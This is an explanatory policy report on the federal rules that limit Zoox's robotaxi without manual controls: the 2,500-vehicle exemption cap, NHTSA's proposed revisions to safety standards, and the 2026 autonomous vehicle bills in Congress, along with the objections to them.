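Dropping the brake pedal requirement would not by itself free Zoox from the 2,500-vehicle limit, because Zoox needs exemptions from seven other standards. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* suggests that it would. The table compares those seven standards with the ones that NHTSA has proposed revising or plans to revise.

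| FMVSS | Subject | In Zoox's exemption? | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | No | — | Planned as of July 2026 |
| 102 | Transmission | No | No gear-position display needed | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping | Yes | Standards would not apply | Proposed 16 March 2026 |
| 108 | Lighting | Yes | Some outdated requirements removed | Proposed; comments due 25 November 2026 |
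| 110 | Tire information | No | Placard goes on the vehicle's left side | Proposed 1 April 2026 |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear visibility | Yes | — | Planned as of July 2026 |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | No | — | Planned as of July 2026 |
| 135 | Brakes | Yes | No pedal needed | Proposed 26 June 2026; comments extended to late August |
| 201 and 208 | Interior impact and crash protection | Yes | Revised rules on sun visors and warning labels | Planned as of July 2026 |
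| 205 | Window glass | Yes | — | Not on NHTSA's July list |

The lighting entry relies on PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, an automated summary of federal rules. NHTSA reasoned that windshield defrosters and wipers serve no comparable safety purpose when nobody needs to see out to drive. Its proposed change to the windshield standards would apply to vehicles built at least 180 days after a final rule.

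The window glass standard is the only one of Zoox's eight missing from NHTSA's July list of proposed and planned revisions, and the agency's inspectors objected to the robotaxi's windshields in 2024. NHTSA has said it is preparing other rules, so it may still revise the glass standard. If it doesn't, Zoox would have to fit different glass or keep renewing an exemption even after the agency finished everything on the list.

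### A driving test for software

In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more new Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Sidley describes earlier plans to test particular driving behaviors and use measures that predict and track safety outcomes. In July, NHTSA added a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards.

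Standards for driving judgment will be much harder to write than an exception for a brake pedal. By law, a federal motor vehicle safety standard must be practicable and state its requirements in objective terms, and a manufacturer must be able to find out whether its vehicle passes. Stopping distance is easy to measure on a test track, but it is much less obvious how to write a repeatable test for good judgment at a busy intersection.

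In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving that takes a different approach. The draft NHTSA released for comment would require a manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and to monitor vehicles after deployment. This avoids reducing driving to a fixed set of tests but relies more on the regulator's judgment, which fits awkwardly with the US system, where manufacturers certify their own compliance.

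A federal driving standard would preempt differing state standards, giving Zoox some of the uniformity it wants, but states could still require permits to carry passengers.

If the consortium runs for its full three years, it will end in 2029, a year after Zoox's exemption expires. The exceptions for pedals, mirrors and wipers could be final well before then. Once Zoox could certify its robotaxi to the revised standards, it would no longer need the exemption, and the exemption's conditions and limit on vehicle numbers would no longer apply. NHTSA could still investigate crashes and seek recalls, but it would have given up its closest supervision of the robotaxi before it had a standard for how the robotaxi drives.

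## The exemption cap and the autonomous vehicle bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the exemption cap of 2,500 vehicles, and it first tried in 2017. The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act that would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, and a Senate committee approved the AV START Act, which would have raised it to 80,000. The full Senate never voted on either bill, and both expired when that Congress ended. A 2021 version of the SELF DRIVE Act and a 2023 draft also had sections on exemptions. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act has no such section, although some reports have said it would raise the cap to 90,000.

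### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) on 5 February 2026. The provision that matters most to Zoox would bar any FMVSS from requiring manual controls, or equipment "intended only to support a human driver", in vehicles that only software can drive. But these vehicles would need to give passengers a way to make them stop safely and then get out, which was one of the unions' concerns about Zoox's petition.

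This would do by statute much of what NHTSA is doing one standard at a time. It would cover the brake pedal, and probably the mirrors, wipers and defroster. It might not cover window glass, which also protects passengers, so Zoox could still need an exemption for its windshields.

Every company would also have to write a safety case supporting its conclusion that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The document would describe the sensors, the backup systems and the conditions in which the vehicle can drive, and explain how the system responds to pedestrians and emergency vehicles and obeys traffic law. DOT would have until 30 September 2027 to write this requirement into an FMVSS.

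The safety case would not need NHTSA's approval, and the agency would see it only on request. The bill therefore extends self-certification from the vehicle to the automated system that drives it. That fits the existing regulatory approach, but it leaves the company to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

The bill would also open the testing route to any developer, including Zoox, which was excluded because it had no certified vehicles on the market in 2015. DOT could authorize limited commercial service as part of the testing. The exemption cap would not apply, but DOT could set its own limits on vehicles, mileage and revenue to prevent what the bill calls "de facto deployment" of noncompliant vehicles.

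On 10 February a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full committee, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) called the bill bipartisan, but Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her support, and the cosponsors that FastDemocracy lists are all Republicans.

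The full committee had still not approved the bill by mid-June. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the committee's members had reached no bipartisan agreement, though its leaders still hoped to add the bill to a larger transportation package.

### What states could still regulate

The SELF DRIVE Act would remove some of the differences between state rules that Zoox's chief executive has complained about, but how many is unclear. Once a company had developed a safety case, no state or city could prohibit the company "in whole or in part" from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interpreted nearly identical language in a January draft to mean that state and local governments could not restrict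 these vehicles.

That reading may be too broad, because the clause concerns making and selling vehicles, not operating them to carry passengers, which is what a permit allows. The bill also preserves state and local power over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion and insurance. But a company without a permit could argue that a state prohibits its vehicle "in part" by refusing to let the vehicle operate.

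Representative Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, offered a substitute text that would protect state authority over a vehicle's operation, as long as that authority was "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system. Under that wording, California could still require Zoox to hold a permit, but it would have more trouble denying one on the grounds that the software drove badly, since that is a judgment about performance.

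The bill would also bar states from requiring their own reports of serious crashes. Companies would instead report to a national database, which state regulators could access under confidentiality rules. People could still sue under common law after a crash.

### Where the 90,000 figure comes from

The higher cap comes from a different bill, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7389). Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced it on the same day as the SELF DRIVE Act. A committee print of *H.R. 7389* (2026) shows that the same subcommittee forwarded both bills on 10 February. This may explain the confusion between them.

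Section 8 of the introduced bill would replace "2,500 vehicles" in the exemption statute with "90,000 vehicles". It would also change how exemptions work:

- An exemption could last five years, instead of two or three.
- NHTSA would have one year to decide a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the application would count as approved, unless NHTSA had explained in writing what was missing.
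- NHTSA would have to publish guidance on how a manufacturer can demonstrate equivalent safety.

Automatic approval is the most questionable of these. Under section 8, a noncompliant vehicle could reach the road without the findings that NHTSA must now make, because the agency had missed a deadline. The sponsors were responding to a real problem, since earlier petitions had waited for years. But the deadline would have made little difference to Zoox, whose petition took less than a year.

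The committee seems to have dropped section 8 in May. The table of contents in a substitute for H.R. 7389, dated 19 May, lists no section on exemptions, though it lists AM radio, the right to repair and daylight saving time. Two days later the committee approved an amended bill by 48 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

The approved bill appears to follow that substitute. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* describes similar contents, and Peters and colleagues found no major provisions on autonomous vehicles in the bill. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still listed the one-year deadline in June, but its summary matches the bill as introduced.

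| Bill | Exemption cap | Vehicles without manual controls | Latest vote found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | Unchanged | FMVSS could not require driver-only equipment | Subcommittee, 12–11, 10 February 2026 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), as introduced | 90,000 | Easier to exempt | Forwarded by subcommittee, 10 February 2026 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, as amended in May | Apparently unchanged | No major provisions | Full committee, 48–1, 21 May 2026 |
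| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Unchanged | Covers commercial trucks and buses only | Full committee, 62–2, 22 May 2026 |

### When the cap would matter to Zoox

Losing the higher cap does not limit Zoox yet, because its fleet is still far below the current cap of 2,500 vehicles in 12 months. That would change if Zoox built robotaxis quickly. At 100 vehicles a week, a reported but unconfirmed figure for its factory's capacity, Zoox would reach the cap in 25 weeks and would then have to wait for the rest of the 12 months to pass before adding more under the exemption. The factory could build 5,200 vehicles a year at that rate, so the cap would leave more than half of its capacity unused. To keep production steady all year, Zoox would have to slow to about 48 vehicles a week.

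A cap of 90,000 vehicles a year would not limit Zoox in practice. At 100 vehicles a week, Zoox would need more than 17 years to build the number section 8 would have allowed in one year. A cap that high would be much more useful to a large carmaker than to a taxi company of Zoox's size.

Waymo's cars don't count against the cap because they keep their manual controls. Zoox could also avoid the cap, without a higher limit, if NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards or Congress passes the SELF DRIVE Act's provision on manual controls. Zoox would also have to resolve the question of its window glass. The cap would seriously constrain Zoox only if its production grows faster than the government can change the rules.

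### Why the truck bill does not settle the matter

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, includes the first federal framework for autonomous trucks and buses in interstate commerce. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which approved the bill, oversees how commercial vehicles operate, through the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. The Energy and Commerce Committee oversees how vehicles are designed, through NHTSA, as Peters and colleagues explain. The framework does not change the FMVSS or the exemption cap.

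The wider bill could still help Zoox if the House attached the SELF DRIVE Act to it. Congress had a deadline of 30 September 2026, and the Senate was still writing its own version in June, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The bill was still contested on 18 November, when Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* on campaigns to make Democrats abandon it.

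### What Zoox, Amazon and AVIA have asked for

Zoox has spoken in favor of federal legislation in general terms. Ron Thaniel, its senior director of policy and regulatory affairs, is a former political appointee at NHTSA. In CoMotion's *From Deploying Robotaxis to White House Policy* (2026), Thaniel said that a federal framework "could help clarify the path towards a safe deployment" of autonomous vehicles nationwide. He was particularly optimistic about companies with purpose-built robotaxis under the current administration and Congress.

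Thaniel did not mention the exemption cap or preemption. The chief executive's wish for one federal standard is closer to a position on preemption, but it is not an endorsement of any bill. No direct statement by Zoox or Amazon on the 90,000 figure or the preemption clause has been found, though they may have made one or told Congress their views privately.

Their trade association, AVIA, has been much more specific. It published a policy framework, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, in January 2025. Its chief executive, Jeff Farrah, presented the recommendations to the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026, the day before Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act. Farrah's testimony, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), lists Amazon and Zoox as separate members.

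AVIA asked Congress to require safety cases, create a national crash database, exempt driverless vehicles from rules on manual controls, and allow commercial service during testing. All four are in the SELF DRIVE Act, and Farrah told the committee that the bill incorporated many of AVIA's priorities. The bill does not include the demonstration program for new vehicle designs or the requirement for privacy plans that AVIA also wanted.

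The recommendations in the testimony do not include a higher exemption cap, possibly because AVIA also represents Waymo, Uber and several truck developers, most of which would gain little from one. Some of AVIA's other requests would not help Zoox. For example, AVIA wants companies to be able to disable a car's manual controls while the computer drives, but Zoox's vehicle has no manual controls.

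On preemption, Farrah argued that only the federal government can set uniform rules for the design, construction and performance of vehicles, and praised the 26 states that had passed laws allowing autonomous vehicles on their roads. This position is more modest than a demand to displace all state regulation, but it leaves open the difficult question of whether a permit decision based on how the software drives is about operation or performance.

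### The objections

Bloomberg Government reported that the unions resisted the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would remove equipment requirements before NHTSA had written new standards, whereas transportation unions wanted the standards written first when they opposed Zoox's petition. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs.

Farrah replied to the concern about jobs by citing a federally funded study that found autonomous trucking would add up to 35,000 jobs a year. That study is about long-haul trucking, so it is weak evidence about taxi drivers. Farrah also cited an estimate that every 1,000 autonomous vehicles need 190 workers to build and service them. That estimate tends to support the unions, because 1,000 ordinary taxis need at least 1,000 drivers.

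Safety groups are divided. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Zoox's petition, according to Covington, but safety advocates had criticized NHTSA's abandoned AV STEP program because it was voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act would partly address that criticism by requiring safety cases, but each company would still judge its own safety case.

The industry answers that NHTSA would keep its powers to investigate vehicles, demand records and pursue recalls. Farrah also pointed to Waymo's record in San Francisco, where its cars had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 8.04 for human drivers. That record is strong evidence for the safety of Waymo's software but much weaker evidence for the safety of Zoox's, and Waymo achieved it in cars that met the existing standards.

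Cities mainly worry about losing control of their streets, though some have little control to lose. In 2023, California's utilities commission approved the expansion of paid robotaxi service in San Francisco despite city officials' opposition. Thaniel told CoMotion that cities are mostly "not our regulators" but are "critical partners", and that Zoox talks to local officials before it starts driving. Supporters of the bill can also point to its protection of traffic laws and congestion management, but neither that protection nor Zoox's talks with officials give a city the right to refuse a robotaxi service.

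Democratic members of Congress don't seem to oppose autonomous vehicles in general. The truck framework passed its committee 62–2, and Covington found that industry largely supported it as well. The framework would require a human operator on school buses and on trucks carrying hazardous materials, give labor a place on the committee that recommends rules, and fund training for workers. A truck's safety case would have to show that the truck drives at least as safely as a human, which is a clearer test than the SELF DRIVE Act's "unreasonable risk". Similar terms for robotaxis might win support from some Democrats, but would also require Zoox to prove more. In June the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly drafting a bill to cover both kinds of vehicle.
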